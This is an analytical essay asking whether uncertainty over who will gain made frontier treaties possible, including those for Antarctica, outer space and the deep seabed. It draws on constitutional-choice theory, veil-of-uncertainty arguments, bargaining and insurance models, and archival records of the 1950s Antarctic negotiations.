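# Uncertainty over who will benefit as a precondition for frontier agreements

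## What is the claim that states agree only while nobody knows who will gain?

A frontier agreement is a treaty on a newly reachable area or resource that no state yet controls. States concluded the best-known ones between 1959 and 1994, for Antarctica, outer space and the deep ocean floor. Some of these treaties set up a freezing regime, whose rules suspend claims to the frontier or forbid its exploitation. Others set up a sharing regime, whose rules divide the gains among states, including those that cannot exploit the frontier themselves. "Regime" is the usual term in international relations. Levy, Young and Zürn (1996) use it for social institutions, made up of principles, norms, rules and procedures, that influence how states and their subjects behave.

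In 1959 the states with territorial claims in Antarctica agreed to stop pressing them. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan lists seven: Argentina, Australia, Chile, France, New Zealand, Norway and the United Kingdom. NTI's *Antarctic Treaty* explains that the drafters froze the claims for as long as the treaty lasts, and that none of the seven has since renounced its claim. But none has directly challenged the continent's international status either. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that no state could own any part of the Moon, which they were then racing each other to reach.

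Agreement on the seabed came much less smoothly. The prize there was manganese nodules, which are lumps of metal ore on the deep ocean floor. Broadus and Hoagland (1984) place the area of greatest interest in the northeast equatorial Pacific, where nodules typically contain about 25% manganese, 1.3% nickel, 1% copper and 0.2% cobalt. States negotiated over the law of the sea, including these nodules, from 1973 to 1982. An overwhelming majority then signed the resulting convention, but several countries did not (Bräuninger and König, 2000, *Making Rules for Governing Global Commons*). Governments later renegotiated the seabed part. A continent and the Moon seem like more to give up than a field of nodules, so the size of the prize alone does not explain why the seabed was harder to agree on.

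| Treaty | Year | Regime | Main terms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Antarctic Treaty | 1959 | Freezing | Suspends territorial claims, bars new ones, reserves the continent for peaceful purposes |
| Outer Space Treaty | 1967 | Freezing | Bars states from appropriating the Moon and other celestial bodies, and from placing nuclear weapons in orbit |
| Moon Agreement | 1979 | Sharing, in outline | Makes the Moon's resources the common heritage of mankind and leaves the rules for exploiting them to later talks |
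| Law of the Sea Convention | 1982 | Sharing | Puts deep-seabed minerals under an International Seabed Authority, which licenses mining and distributes benefits |
| Madrid Protocol | 1991 | Freezing | Forbids mining in Antarctica |
| Implementation Agreement (seabed) | 1994 | Sharing, revised | Rewrites the 1982 seabed rules to meet industrial states' objections |

"Common heritage of mankind" is the legal principle that an area belongs to no state and its benefits are to be shared.

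One explanation for the pattern is that states sign such treaties while exploitation is out of reach and no government can tell whether it would come out ahead. Later somebody finds out what the frontier is worth, or one state pulls clear of the rest, and the deal comes apart. That story contains four claims, and they need separate tests:

1. The infeasibility claim: states agree only while nobody can yet exploit the frontier.
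2. The unknown-winner claim: states agree only while nobody knows who would get the gains.
3. The revealed-value claim: agreements come apart once the frontier proves valuable.
4. The clear-leader claim: agreements come apart once one state clearly leads in the technology for exploiting it.

The infeasibility claim and the unknown-winner claim are easy to confuse because infeasibility and ignorance about who will gain often occur together, though they don't have to. In 1967 nobody could mine the Moon, yet anyone could see that the two states with large rockets would probably get there first. That case fits the infeasibility claim well but the unknown-winner claim rather badly.

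The two claims about collapse also differ. A survey that doubles everybody's estimate of what the nodules are worth reduces level uncertainty, which is not knowing how large the total gains will be. It may not change distributional uncertainty, which is not knowing who will get them. A breakthrough in one country's mining equipment has roughly the opposite effect.

Because of the word "only", the infeasibility and unknown-winner claims each state a necessary condition when read literally, so one solid counterexample would refute either. The theorists who supplied the idea argued for a softer version, in which uncertainty merely makes agreement easier. That version can be true despite a few counterexamples, but it is harder to test.

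### From constitutions to treaties

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock asked how self-interested people could agree unanimously on a constitution, meaning the rules for making later collective decisions. They argue in the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* that someone who picks a voting rule for a long run of future decisions does not know whether she will usually be in the winning or the losing coalition. She therefore assumes she will sometimes be in each, and her own interest leads her to a rule that would serve a person whose preferences fell more or less at random.

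Buchanan and Tullock also describe when someone would back a self-serving rule instead. She would have to foresee which issues will come up and how the generally efficient rule would settle some of them. She would have to dislike some of those results and know of another rule that did better for her. Her gain would have to exceed her losses under that rule on all remaining issues, and everybody else would have to accept the rule. Buchanan and Tullock concede that people often foresee and dislike particular results. They think the argument still holds because weighing up all the remaining issues takes something close to omniscience, and because the others would refuse.

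That last safeguard is weaker between states, because a government that cannot get the rule it wants can decline to sign and, if it has the means, exploit the frontier outside the treaty.

The clear-leader claim derives from the same chapter. Buchanan and Tullock say that their analysis works only among people who approach the constitution as equals, in the sense that there is no predictable basis for a permanent coalition. Members of a group that knew it was dominant would never, on purely economic motives, choose rules that gave everyone else an equal part. They add that if people can move between groups, coalitions will not last and the analysis applies again. The equivalent question for frontiers is whether technological leads change hands. A state that leads today but expects others to overtake it still has some reason to want general rules.

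Brennan and Buchanan (1985), in *The Reason of Rules*, extended this to rules in general. They argue that people agree more easily when choosing rules than when making choices within them, because the generality and permanence of rules make it harder for each person to tell what is in his interest. A dairy farmer will fight a cut in milk price supports because he can see what it would cost him. He might support a rule that ended political interference with all prices, because its net effect on his wealth is much harder to work out. Rules are also expected to last. A balanced-budget rule that applied to only one budget would hardly be a rule, and the longer a rule lasts, the less anyone can predict how it will affect him.

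Brennan and Buchanan argue that a self-interested person who is uncertain about who will benefit concentrates on ruling out disasters. They imagine a community that picks one member at random to decide who goes to prison and for how long. Every citizen has the same chance of being picked, yet almost all would reject the scheme, because they could lose far more than they could gain. People in this position tend to favour arrangements whose results they could accept wherever they ended up. Brennan and Buchanan conclude only that uncertainty makes agreement "more rather than less likely". How much more likely depends on how strongly the parties dislike gambles and on what happens if they fail to agree. *Voting behind the Veil of Ignorance* (Ginzburg 2024) uses a formal model to show that a project needing the consent of two factions can pass only while there is enough uncertainty about which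 of them will gain.

In Brennan and Buchanan's account, uncertainty about who will gain depends partly on how the rules are drafted. A treaty that covers every celestial body indefinitely makes it much harder for states to predict whether they will gain than a ten-year licence for one crater on the Moon would. If they are right, negotiators can increase their own uncertainty by writing broader and longer-lasting rules.

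### Two different veils

Brennan and Buchanan called this condition a veil of uncertainty, meaning the actual difficulty of predicting how a lasting, general rule will affect one's own interests. The term is easily confused with the philosopher John Rawls's more famous veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing who they are.

*Veil of Ignorance Rules in Constitutional Law* (Vermeule, 2001) clearly distinguishes Rawls's veil of ignorance from the uncertainty that real decision-makers face. Rawls's chooser knows what a decision will do for persons A and B, but does not know which of them she is. A real decision-maker usually knows that she is A, but may not know whether A or B will gain more. In negotiations over the Moon, a Rawlsian delegate would know that the country with the best rockets will collect the metals, but not which country she represents.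 An actual delegate in 1967 knew her country, but was unsure what the Moon held and who would be able to fetch it.

Rawls and the economist John Harsanyi both reasoned this way, but they disagreed about what the chooser would pick. Harsanyi's chooser assumes an equal chance of being anyone and maximizes average well-being. Rawls's chooser applies maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Two states might have to choose between a free-for-all, which leaves the winner with 10 units of well-being and the loser with 0, and a sharing rule that leaves each with 4. Harsanyi's chooser takes the free-for-all because its average is 5 rather than 4, while Rawls's chooser shares because the worst outcome is then 4 rather than 0. So even complete ignorance of one's own position does not guarantee a sharing regime.

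In frontier agreements, the veil of uncertainty is a fact about what governments know in a given year, so a geological survey or a successful test flight can reduce it, whereas no event can lift the veil of ignorance, which belongs to an argument about justice. The veil of uncertainty also comes in degrees. Brennan and Buchanan say that real choosers may approach it without ever fully reaching it, and that it matches Rawls's construction only in the limiting case. In 1967, for example, a poor country with no space programme probably knew that it would not be among the first to mine the Moon, though it was uncertain about a great deal else.

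Vermeule points out a drawback that enthusiasts tend to overlook. People who cannot tell what they would gain from a decision have less reason to favour themselves, but also less reason to act at all. He is writing about officials under the US Constitution, but the point applies fairly directly to diplomacy. Governments that see no stake in a frontier may let a treaty through, or may never bother to negotiate one.

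### Young and international regimes

The political scientist Oran Young brought the idea into the study of treaties, after first dismissing Rawls's version of it. In a note to *International Regimes* (1980), he remarked that real actors will virtually never operate behind a Rawlsian veil. In *The politics of international regime formation* (1989), he asked why states succeed in forming regimes for some cross-border problems and fail with others that look much the same. Drawing on Brennan and Buchanan, he proposed a model called institutional bargaining, in which parties search for a package they can all accept. In *Political leadership and regime formation* (1991), he distinguished Rawls's veil, behind which participants do not know their roles, from the veil of uncertainty, which comes from whatever makes it hard to predict how an arrangement will affect one's interests over time.

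Young also noted that states can have mixed interests even without uncertainty. West Germany was both a major source and a major victim of acid rain, and he thought this made a regime easier to reach in Europe than in North America. A state on both sides of a problem behaves somewhat like one that does not know which side it will be on. Anyone who attributes a treaty to uncertainty therefore has to check that the parties did not simply have mixed interests.

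The theory is harder to apply to treaties than to constitutions because Brennan and Buchanan's account depends heavily on permanence, and states can withdraw from most treaties. A government that expects to leave as soon as the rules begin to hurt can sign with little risk and without thinking about its distant future, so its signature is weak evidence about the role of uncertainty. This is a commitment problem, in which a party cannot credibly promise today to keep a deal that it will later gain by breaking. Because states can leave, the two claims about collapse also need their own evidence. Young studied how regimes form, and he cautioned that a shock may affect the survival of an existing regime differently from the creation of a new one.

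### A modern version for space

Douglas Ligor and Luke Matthews, researchers at the think tank RAND, applied the argument to space in *Outer Space and the Veil of Ignorance* (2022). They use Rawls's phrase but describe the veil of uncertainty, since their countries know who they are. They argue that the diplomats of 1967 could ban colonial claims to celestial bodies because they did not know what the future of space would look like. If commercial mining of the Moon had been possible then, they say, national interest would have skewed the drafting. They compare it to a baseball game in which the teams don't settle what counts as a home run until a batter hits the foul pole, when each side has too much at stake in the answer.

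Ligor and Matthews think this chance is still open for asteroids. Only a limited number of near-Earth asteroids hold valuable minerals, so there will probably be few winners, and nobody yet knows who they will be. They suggest giving developing countries a share of the profits from what others mine, after deducting the first movers' costs, and giving the miners limited but secure rights to their sites. They reason the same way about orbital debris. Countries will not agree to pay for clean-up based on past launches, because everyone knows who made them, but they might agree to pay based on future debris, because nobody knows who will produce the most. They think it will be too late once a company has set up a mine on the Moon or an asteroid.

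The parties to the Moon Agreement undertook to set up a regime for exploiting the Moon's resources "as such exploitation is about to become feasible" (quoted in United Nations, 2019, which counts 18 ratifications). If states agree only while nobody knows who will gain, that is close to the worst time to bargain over shares.

The RAND case has weaknesses. Ligor and Matthews cite the International Seabed Authority as a precedent for space mining, although it came out of a negotiation that several countries refused to endorse. They also say that the United States and the Soviet Union dominated space when states made the early treaties, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that nobody could guess who would lead. Their most telling observation is that states have agreed no new binding and broadly supported rules for space since 1976. Nobody knew during those decades who would win at asteroid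 mining, yet no sharing regime with broad support followed, so uncertainty about the winner may be necessary for a frontier agreement but was plainly not enough.

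## How could not knowing who will gain make agreement easier, and when would it not?

Brennan and Buchanan held that uncertainty makes agreement more likely, but they did not work out by how much or for which parties. Economists and political scientists have since built small mathematical models to work this out. Uncertainty makes agreement more likely in some of these models and less likely in others, depending mostly on what the parties are uncertain about and how much they dislike risk.

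### A treaty as insurance

Two states racing for the same prize can insure against losing only before they know who will win, much as a homeowner can insure against lightning only before it strikes. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, illustrates this in *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) with a race between the United States and China for a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for one actor to impose its will on all others. In the example, each side has 10 units of resources today, and the winner will have 10,000 and the loser 1.

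Both powers are risk-averse, meaning they prefer a sure amount to a gamble with the same average. Forethought represents this by setting utility equal to the base-10 logarithm of resources, so going from 1 unit to 10 adds as much utility as going from 1,000 to 10,000. Winning then has a utility of 4 and losing a utility of 0. A power whose chance of winning is p expects a utility of 4p from the race, and its rival expects 4(1 − p).

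A party's certainty equivalent is the sure amount that it values as much as a given gamble. Since 10^(4p) sure units give a utility of 4p, the two sides' certainty equivalents are 10^(4p) and 10^(4(1 − p)). At even odds, both are 100. Each side would gain about 5,000 units on average from the race, but would give it up for any sure amount over 100.

The surplus from a deal is what remains of the total after each party has received its certainty equivalent of having no deal:

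S(p) = 10,000 − 10^(4p) − 10^(4(1 − p))

| Leader's chance of winning | Leader's certainty equivalent | Rival's certainty equivalent | Surplus | Surplus as share of total | Division if they halve the surplus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 100 | 100 | 9,800 | 98% | 50 : 50 |
| 0.80 | 1,585 | 6.3 | 8,409 | 84% | 58 : 42 |
| 0.90 | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 | 60% | 70 : 30 |
| 0.95 | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,689 | 37% | 82 : 18 |
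| 0.99 | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 | 9% | 96 : 4 |

An equal split gives each side 5,000 units, which has a utility of about 3.7. A side with probability p of taking everything accepts this if 4p is no more than 3.7, so an equal split suits both sides when p is between about 0.08 and 0.92. A power with a 90% chance of taking everything would still prefer a guaranteed half, but it could hold out for more because its rival would accept almost anything. With a 99% chance, it would insist on at least 91% of the total.

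In this model, a lead makes deals lopsided long before it makes them impossible. If that is right, the clear-leader claim is too simple. As a lead grows, we should first see treaties with more lopsided terms, and only much later no treaties at all.

### What learning does to the surplus

Suppose the odds are even, and a test flight will soon give one side or the other a 90% chance. The surplus is 9,800 now and will be 6,016 whichever side the flight favours. The surplus can also fall on average when news might bring the odds closer to even. If one side already has an 80% chance, and the next test will move that to 65% or 95% with equal probability, the surplus will either rise from 8,409 to 9,577 or fall to 3,689, for an average of 6,633.

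Forethought proves that this holds for any starting odds. A party that updates its beliefs correctly cannot expect them to move in a particular direction, because it would already have moved them. The expected value of tomorrow's p is therefore today's p (p is a martingale). The surplus is a concave function of p because its second derivative, −16(ln 10)²(10^(4p) + 10^(4(1 − p))), is always negative. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a concave function over several points is never higher than its value at their average. The expected surplus therefore never rises as the parties learn, and it falls whenever the news can move the odds.

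This doesn't make both sides want to sign early. If they would split the surplus equally whenever they signed, the side with the 80% chance would get 5,789 units today and either 5,186 or 8,154 after the test. Allowing for its dislike of risk, it values waiting at about 6,500 units, so it would rather wait. The rival values waiting at about 2,980. Together these come to less than 10,000, so the rival can offer the leader 6,700 units today and keep 3,300, and both do better than by waiting. Forethought concludes that both powers should prefer to deal early, with the weaker one compensating the stronger.

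The proof assumes that both sides see the same evidence, agree on the odds, bargain without friction, and know the size of the prize. It also assumes that both will keep the deal, which is a separate problem.

News about the size of the prize works differently from news about the odds. If a survey shows that the winner will get 20,000 units and the odds stay even, each side's certainty equivalent rises only from 100 to 141, and the surplus rises slightly as a share of the total, from 98.0% to 98.6%. This model alone therefore does not support the revealed-value claim. Discovering that a frontier is valuable gives states more reason to share it, unless the discovery also shows who will benefit. It may also give them more reason to cheat, but that affects keeping agreements rather than making them.

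### When the insurance is worth little

Not knowing who will win gives risk-neutral powers no extra reason to agree, because they care only about their average payoff. Each side's certainty equivalent is that average, which is 10,000p + (1 − p) for one and 10,000(1 − p) + p for the other. These add up to 10,001 whatever p is, which is all the race would leave the two of them, so there is no surplus to divide. They might still want a treaty to save the cost of racing, but they could save just as much if everyone knew who would win.

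Milder risk aversion also shrinks the surplus. In a smaller example, Forethought sets utility equal to the square root of resources. With that utility in the 10,000-to-1 race, the surplus at even odds is 49% of the total instead of 98%. When the leader's chance of winning is 0.9, it is 18% instead of 60%. The leader refuses an equal split once its chance passes about 0.70.

The stakes matter at least as much. The loser of the race drops from 10 units to 1, which is close to ruin, while a state that failed to mine the seabed faced no comparable loss. Suppose two states already have 10,000 units each and race at even odds for a frontier worth 100. With the same logarithmic utility, each values its chance at 49.9 units, and the surplus is a quarter of one percent of the prize. Insurance is a strong motive where a frontier decides who dominates, but a very weak one where it would add only a little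 to what states already have. Most of the treaties of 1959 to 1994 look closer to the second case.

All these figures depend on the two sides agreeing on the odds, but when nobody can tell who will win, each side may believe that it will. If each puts its own chance at 0.9, each demands at least 3,981 units. The demands total 7,962, which is below 10,000, so a deal is still possible, though neither side can get much more than 60%. If each puts its chance at 0.95, each demands at least 6,310 units, and the total of 12,619 is more than there is to divide. A deal becomes impossible when both sides put their chances above about 0.925. With square-root utility, that threshold is about 0.70, and for risk-neutral powers almost any shared optimism rules out a deal.

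Two powers that each claim a 95% chance of winning cannot agree, but learning can help them. If a failed launch persuades both that the true odds are 90 to 10, a surplus of 6,016 appears. The unknown-winner claim therefore holds only if the parties are uncertain in the same way. If engineers on both sides were confident of winning, the outcome would be uncertain in the ordinary sense, but the two sides would still fail to agree.

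Uncertainty can even block a deal among people who agree on all the odds. Finus and Pintassilgo (2009), in *The Role of Uncertainty and Learning*, cite a result on trade reform by Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik (1991). When voters cannot tell who will gain from a reform, they tend to keep the status quo, even if the reform is good on balance and nobody minds risk. For example, a reform might give one unit each to 60 of 100 workers and take one unit from each of the other 40. Forty-five workers already know they will gain. The other 55 know only that 15 of them will gain and 40 will lose, so each expects to lose on average and votes no. The reform fails, although 60 workers would have backed it had they known who would gain.

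Uncertainty can make agreement harder when only some parties face it. Once the sure winners are known, everyone still uncertain has below-average prospects. Frontier negotiations often involve a few states that can expect to do well and many that cannot tell whether they will benefit.

### Treaties that a country can stay out of

Environmental economists usually assume that governments are risk-neutral, which removes the insurance motive, but some have found that uncertainty helps anyway. Na and Shin (1998), in *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, studied three countries deciding whether to join a treaty on cutting pollution. Each country pays for its own cuts, while all three benefit from the total. They know that some will benefit more than others, but at first they don't know which. All three join if they negotiate before finding out, but at least one stays out if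 they negotiate afterwards.

Finus and Pintassilgo, in *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, show why with a numerical version of the model in which three countries gain 1, 2 and 3 respectively from each unit of total cuts. Cutting y units costs any country y²/2. Treaty members choose the cuts that are best for them jointly, and each outsider chooses the cuts that are best for itself.

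Before learning, every country expects a benefit of 2 per unit cut. If all three joined, each would cut 6 units and expect a payoff of 2 × 18 − 18 = 18. If one stayed out, it would cut 2 units, the other two would cut 4 each, and it would expect 2 × 10 − 2 = 18. Each country is therefore indifferent, and all three join only because Finus and Pintassilgo assume that an indifferent country joins.

Once the countries learn their benefits, the one with a benefit of 1 leaves, because its payoff would be 18 − 18 = 0 as a member and 10.5 outside, where it would cut 1 unit while the others cut 5 each. The country with a benefit of 2 then leaves too, because it would get 9.5 in a treaty of two and 10 with no treaty. The combined payoff of the three countries falls from 54 to 29.

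Finus and Pintassilgo separate three effects of learning. The information effect is the benefit of choosing policies with better knowledge, and it cannot be negative. The strategic effect appears when countries act separately. Without a treaty, uninformed countries in the example cut 2 units each, while informed ones cut 1, 2 and 3. The total is the same, but unequal cuts cost more, so the combined payoff is 29 instead of 30. The distributional effect is the loss of members who learn that the treaty does little for them. This effect is closest to the argument about frontiers, and it accounts for nearly all of the harm from learning in the example.

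A side payment can keep the treaty together when countries know who will gain. The three countries earn a total of 54 units inside the treaty, while the payoffs each could get by leaving alone add up to 51. If the country that benefits most pays the one that benefits least about 12 units, no country wants to leave. The 3 units left over make this treaty more stable than the one signed without knowing who would gain, under which countries did equally well by staying or leaving.

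Finus and Pintassilgo then allowed any number of countries and varied what was uncertain. They also added an intermediate case in which countries join first, then learn before setting their cuts.

| What is uncertain | Members if countries join before learning | Members if they learn first | What gives the highest total payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who benefits most, without side payments | 3 | 2 (no treaty if there are only three countries) | Not learning |
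| Who benefits most, with side payments | 3 | 3, or more from nine countries up | Not learning with four to nine countries; learning first with ten or more |
| How large the benefits are for everyone | 3 | 3 | Learning, before or after joining |
| Whose costs are lowest, without side payments | 3 | 2 | Joining first, then learning |
| Whose costs are lowest, with side payments | 3 | 3 | Learning, before or after joining |

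Na and Shin's result holds clearly only in the top row, where countries are uncertain about who benefits and cannot pay each other. Even there, in a world of 190 countries, the uncertainty produces a treaty with only three members instead of two. Fujita's *The Effects of Learning on the Existence of Stable International Environmental Agreements* also extends the three-country model to many countries and finds no significant difference between negotiating before and after learning.

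Kolstad (2003), in *Uncertainty in Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, cautions that Na and Shin proved that countries are better off negotiating early, which is not quite the same as proving that they find it easier to agree. Game theorists mostly study which outcomes are stable and say much less about how hard it is to reach them.

### Risks that a treaty can share and risks that it cannot

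Charles Kolstad and Alistair Ulph (2008, 2011) studied uncertainty over pollution damage that, once known, is the same for every country. In their model, the only stable treaty is the smallest one whose members find it worthwhile to cut emissions. If a unit of emissions harms each country by a tenth of what the polluter gains from it, the treaty needs ten members. If one left, the other nine would stop cutting, so nobody leaves. Ulph, Pintassilgo and Finus (2018), in *Uncertainty, Learning and International Environmental Agreements*, report that for most parameter values the countries in this model did best when they never learned how large the damage was. Finus and Pintassilgo reached the opposite conclusion about the same kind of uncertainty, using costs that rise more and more steeply instead of in a straight line. Because the result depends on the shape of the cost curve, neither finding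 is strong evidence on its own.

Ulph and colleagues then made the countries risk-averse and ran 500,000 simulations. With no risk aversion, never learning gave the highest expected utility in 87% of cases, and learning before joining did so in 11%. At the highest level of risk aversion they tried, the figures were 2% and 92%. Learning before joining was already ahead, by 62% to 36%, when the risk-aversion parameter was 0.99. A value of 1 corresponds to logarithmic utility, which Forethought used. Risk aversion of about this level makes an early deal very attractive to the two racing powers in Forethought's analysis, but it makes countries better off waiting in most of these simulations.

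One of their smaller simulations shows how this happens. Twenty countries do not know whether damage will be low or high, and the odds are even. If they wait to find out, 17 join when damage is low and 8 when it is high, an average of 12.5. If they have to decide before they know, 11 join when they are slightly risk-averse and 8 when they are very risk-averse. Risk-averse countries give more weight to the high-damage case, in which cutting is worthwhile even for a small group. Since only the smallest worthwhile treaty is stable, the treaty shrinks.

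The model of Ulph and colleagues does not conflict with the insurance model, because the two deal with different kinds of risk. In the race, one side's loss is the other's gain, so a division fixed in advance cancels the risk for both. In the model of Ulph and colleagues, every country suffers the same damage, so a treaty cannot insure them against it. For example, if two powers will either both have 10,000 units or both have 1, an agreement to split everything equally leaves each with the same gamble as before. Risk aversion therefore pushes states towards an early deal when they are unsure about their shares, but gives them a reason to wait when the risk is common to all.

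The one partial exception is that parties can trade a common risk if one of them minds it less. In another of Forethought's examples, Annie and Bob will each have 100 units if a shared prize turns out large and 10 if it turns out small. Annie is risk-neutral and Bob is risk-averse. Bob promises Annie 30 units in the good case, and she promises him 8 in the bad one. Her average rises from 55 to 66, and Bob's uncertain share becomes worth as much to him as a guaranteed 35.5 units, up from 31.6. Similarly, a rich country could guarantee a poor one a modest payment from a frontier in return for most of the gains if the frontier proves valuable.

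At a real frontier, both the total gains and how they will be divided are uncertain. Finus and Pintassilgo conclude that the veil of uncertainty may help when uncertainty about the distribution of the gains outweighs uncertainty about their total size, and the insurance model supports the same conclusion.

This also partly settles an older dispute that Kolstad reviews. Young thought that uncertainty about individual gains makes treaties easier to reach. The economist Richard Cooper (1989), who studied the history of international public health agreements, thought that countries rarely cooperate until they have resolved most of their uncertainty. The governments Cooper studied disagreed about how diseases spread, and therefore about whether any joint measure would work. Their uncertainty was about whether cooperation would bring any gains at all, while Young was writing about uncertainty over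 who would receive them.

The basic mechanism in models of pollution treaties should also apply to a resource that only one party can take. States with the same prospects want similar treaties, and a state that learns it has little to gain drops out unless somebody pays it. The models' membership numbers should not carry over, because a country outside a climate treaty takes nothing from the members by breathing clean air, while a tonne of ore that one state mines is gone for the rest. Finus and Pintassilgo cite a general finding that cooperation is easy to sustain when it harms outsiders and hard when it benefits them.

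The two kinds of regime differ on that test. Under a freezing regime, members leave the resource in the ground, where an outsider can dig it up without competition, so any state able to do so is at least as tempted to stay out as it would be with a climate treaty. A sharing regime can encourage states to join if its members pool their technology or refuse to recognise outsiders' claims, because outsiders then lose something by being excluded. The number of members also matters less than in a pollution treaty, where three countries that cut emissions do some good whatever the others do. A mining ban achieves almost nothing if it leaves out the one state able to mine.

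### Bargaining over rules that last

Brennan and Buchanan thought permanence makes agreement easier, because nobody can foresee how a lasting rule will affect them. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, gives a reason to expect the reverse. He points out that states almost never face a simple choice between cooperating and not cooperating. There are many ways to write a treaty, and governments have to settle on one before they can enforce it.

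His model has two stages. Two states first bargain over two deals, x and y, where x gives the first state a larger share. Each would rather have either deal than none, but they disagree about which is better. They hold out until one gives in, and each incurs a loss for every year without a treaty (c₁ for the first state and c₂ for the second). In the second stage, they enforce the chosen deal by threatening to stop cooperating if the other side cheats.

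Both states discount the future at a rate r, and a low r means that they care a lot about later years. The prize for holding out is the yearly difference between the deals, added up over the future, which comes to (x − y)/r. If neither state gives in at once, the expected delay is

(x − y) / (r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

As the discount rate r approaches zero, the expected delay before agreement grows without limit. Suppose the better deal gives a state 60% and the worse one 40%, and each side loses 0.1 for every year without agreement. The expected delay is two years at a discount rate of 10% and ten years at 2%. If the deals are instead 80% and 20%, the delays are ten and fifty years. A long future makes a treaty easier to enforce, because cheats have more to lose, but it also gives states more reason to hold out for better terms.

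The contradiction probably arises only because Fearon's states know which deal favours them and Brennan and Buchanan's citizens do not. If neither state could tell whether x or y would suit it better, the expected difference between them would be zero for both, and neither would have a reason to hold out. Permanence raises the stakes of whatever the parties can already foresee. It helps agreement when they can foresee very little and hurts it when they have a fair idea of who will mine and who will receive royalties. Drafting broader and longer-lasting rules, as Brennan and Buchanan's argument seems to recommend, could backfire badly in the latter case.

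Fearon also notes that states have no reason to bargain seriously when they expect no deal to be enforceable. A government can concede the better terms at any time because it doesn't intend to observe them. A quick and friendly negotiation may therefore mean either that nobody knew who would gain or that nobody expected the treaty to bind.

States can also deal with an uncertain future by promising less. In *Loosening the ties that bind* (2001), the political scientist Barbara Koremenos models states that are unsure how an agreement will divide the gains and find out as they gain experience with it. The greater the uncertainty, the more likely they are to limit the agreement's duration and plan to renegotiate. Noise, meaning variation that makes it hard to tell how the agreement is working, makes them less likely to plan for renegotiation. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos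 2005) treats an end date as a form of insurance, which states use more when they are more uncertain and more risk-averse, and less when it is burdensome.

The typical treaty in the random sample behind *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos 2016) has an end date, as do just over half of the environmental agreements and over 80% of the economic ones. Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001), in *Rational Design*, compared case studies of international institutions and found that flexibility increased with uncertainty about the state of the world in all five cases that tested the idea, and with conflict over distribution in three of four. *Uncertainty, Context, and the Duration of International Agreements* argues that, besides uncertainty, the institutions already in place when states negotiate shape how long they commit themselves.

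This evidence only partly supports Brennan and Buchanan. Uncertain states do sign treaties, but they seem to protect themselves with short commitments more than they accept permanent ones. The space regime is an exception, and Koremenos and colleagues use the Outer Space Treaty as their example of an institution built on rigid promises. They acknowledge that rigidity can be useful, particularly when each side's benefit depends on the other carrying out the exact terms.

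An end date has a serious drawback in a frontier agreement. Suppose two powers with even odds of winning agree to equal shares for twenty years, and by the time they renegotiate, one has a 99% chance of winning. If they then halve the surplus as in the table above, the new division is 96 to 4. The original deal insured the weaker power only during the years when it didn't need insurance. Forethought raises this objection to its own proposal for negotiating in stages, and adds that both sides might race for the strongest position at renegotiation and so wreck the original deal. Flexible terms make it easier to sign before anyone knows who will gain, mainly because they postpone deciding who gets what until the powers know who is likely to win.

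States that expect to rise have the most to gain from delaying an agreement. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* argues that a state which expects to become more powerful gives something up when it accepts terms that are hard to leave. It should want a short treaty or an easy exit, while a state that expects to fall behind should want the rules to last. If neither had any idea who would lead, they would have much less reason to argue over the exit clause. A hard fight over withdrawal or duration is therefore some evidence that the parties already have a guess about who will lead.

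## Did ignorance of its resources make the Antarctic agreements possible?

The idea that states agree because they cannot tell who will gain fits the Antarctic mining talks of the 1980s better than the Antarctic Treaty, because the governments in those talks made that argument themselves. The same uncertainty existed when twelve governments signed the treaty in December 1959, since nobody had seen much of the continent, let alone surveyed it for ore. But the American records of the 1950s are mostly about Soviet bases, and the negotiators left minerals out of the treaty.

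### What the 1959 treaty froze

Under Article IV of the treaty, no state gives up a claim by signing, and none has to recognise another state's claim. Nothing a state does in Antarctica while the treaty is in force can support or weaken a claim, and no state may make a new claim or enlarge an old one. The seven claimants could accept these terms, including Argentina, Chile and the United Kingdom, whose claims overlap. So could the United States and the Soviet Union, which recognised no claims but reserved the right to make their own. The treaty also bans military activity, opens every station to inspection and protects freedom of research.

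According to the introductory note to *Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities*, the negotiators considered covering minerals but decided that it would be premature. In *U.S. Involvement in Antarctica and the Origin of the Minerals Convention*, the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (1989) explains that there was no pressing need and that the negotiators knew how hard a broader agreement would be. The second reason is hard to reconcile with the theory, because if ignorance made it easy to settle who would own the minerals, it should have been easy in 1959.

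American officials knew very little about Antarctica's resources. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 272d Meeting of the National Security Council* (1956) records that in January 1956 President Eisenhower asked what the United States would get in return for the expense of claiming part of the continent. The head of the National Science Foundation replied that scientists knew hardly anything about its economic resources. Eisenhower doubted that any minerals found there would be worth much, because they would cost so much to extract. Admiral Donald Duncan advised doing nothing about claims until the coming research showed what was there. At this stage, ignorance was a reason to wait, which is consistent with Vermeule's point about people who see no stake in a decision.

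Boggs (1957) circulated a draft policy to officials in *Memorandum From the Director of the National Security Council Secretariat*. The draft described Antarctica as having "little or no present economic value", though it said the continent might have other, as yet undetermined, value. Its first objective was to keep control in friendly hands and exclude "our most probable enemies", and access to natural resources was the last of three. It recommended that the United States announce its own claim by January 1959. Ignorance of Antarctica's resources evidently did not prevent a plan to claim territory there.

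### Soviet bases mattered more than minerals

The Soviet Union sent scientists to Antarctica for the International Geophysical Year, a worldwide research programme that began in July 1957. They built stations in the sector that Australia claims and seemed to intend to stay. The CIA's *Soviet Reactions to Possible United States Actions on Antarctica* listed science among the main Soviet interests, alongside political, economic and military ones. In the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at a Department of State-Joint Chiefs of Staff Meeting* (1958), one diplomat expected Soviet policy in Antarctica to become increasingly aggressive, and Admiral Arleigh Burke worried that the Navy was "building a house on someone else's lot".

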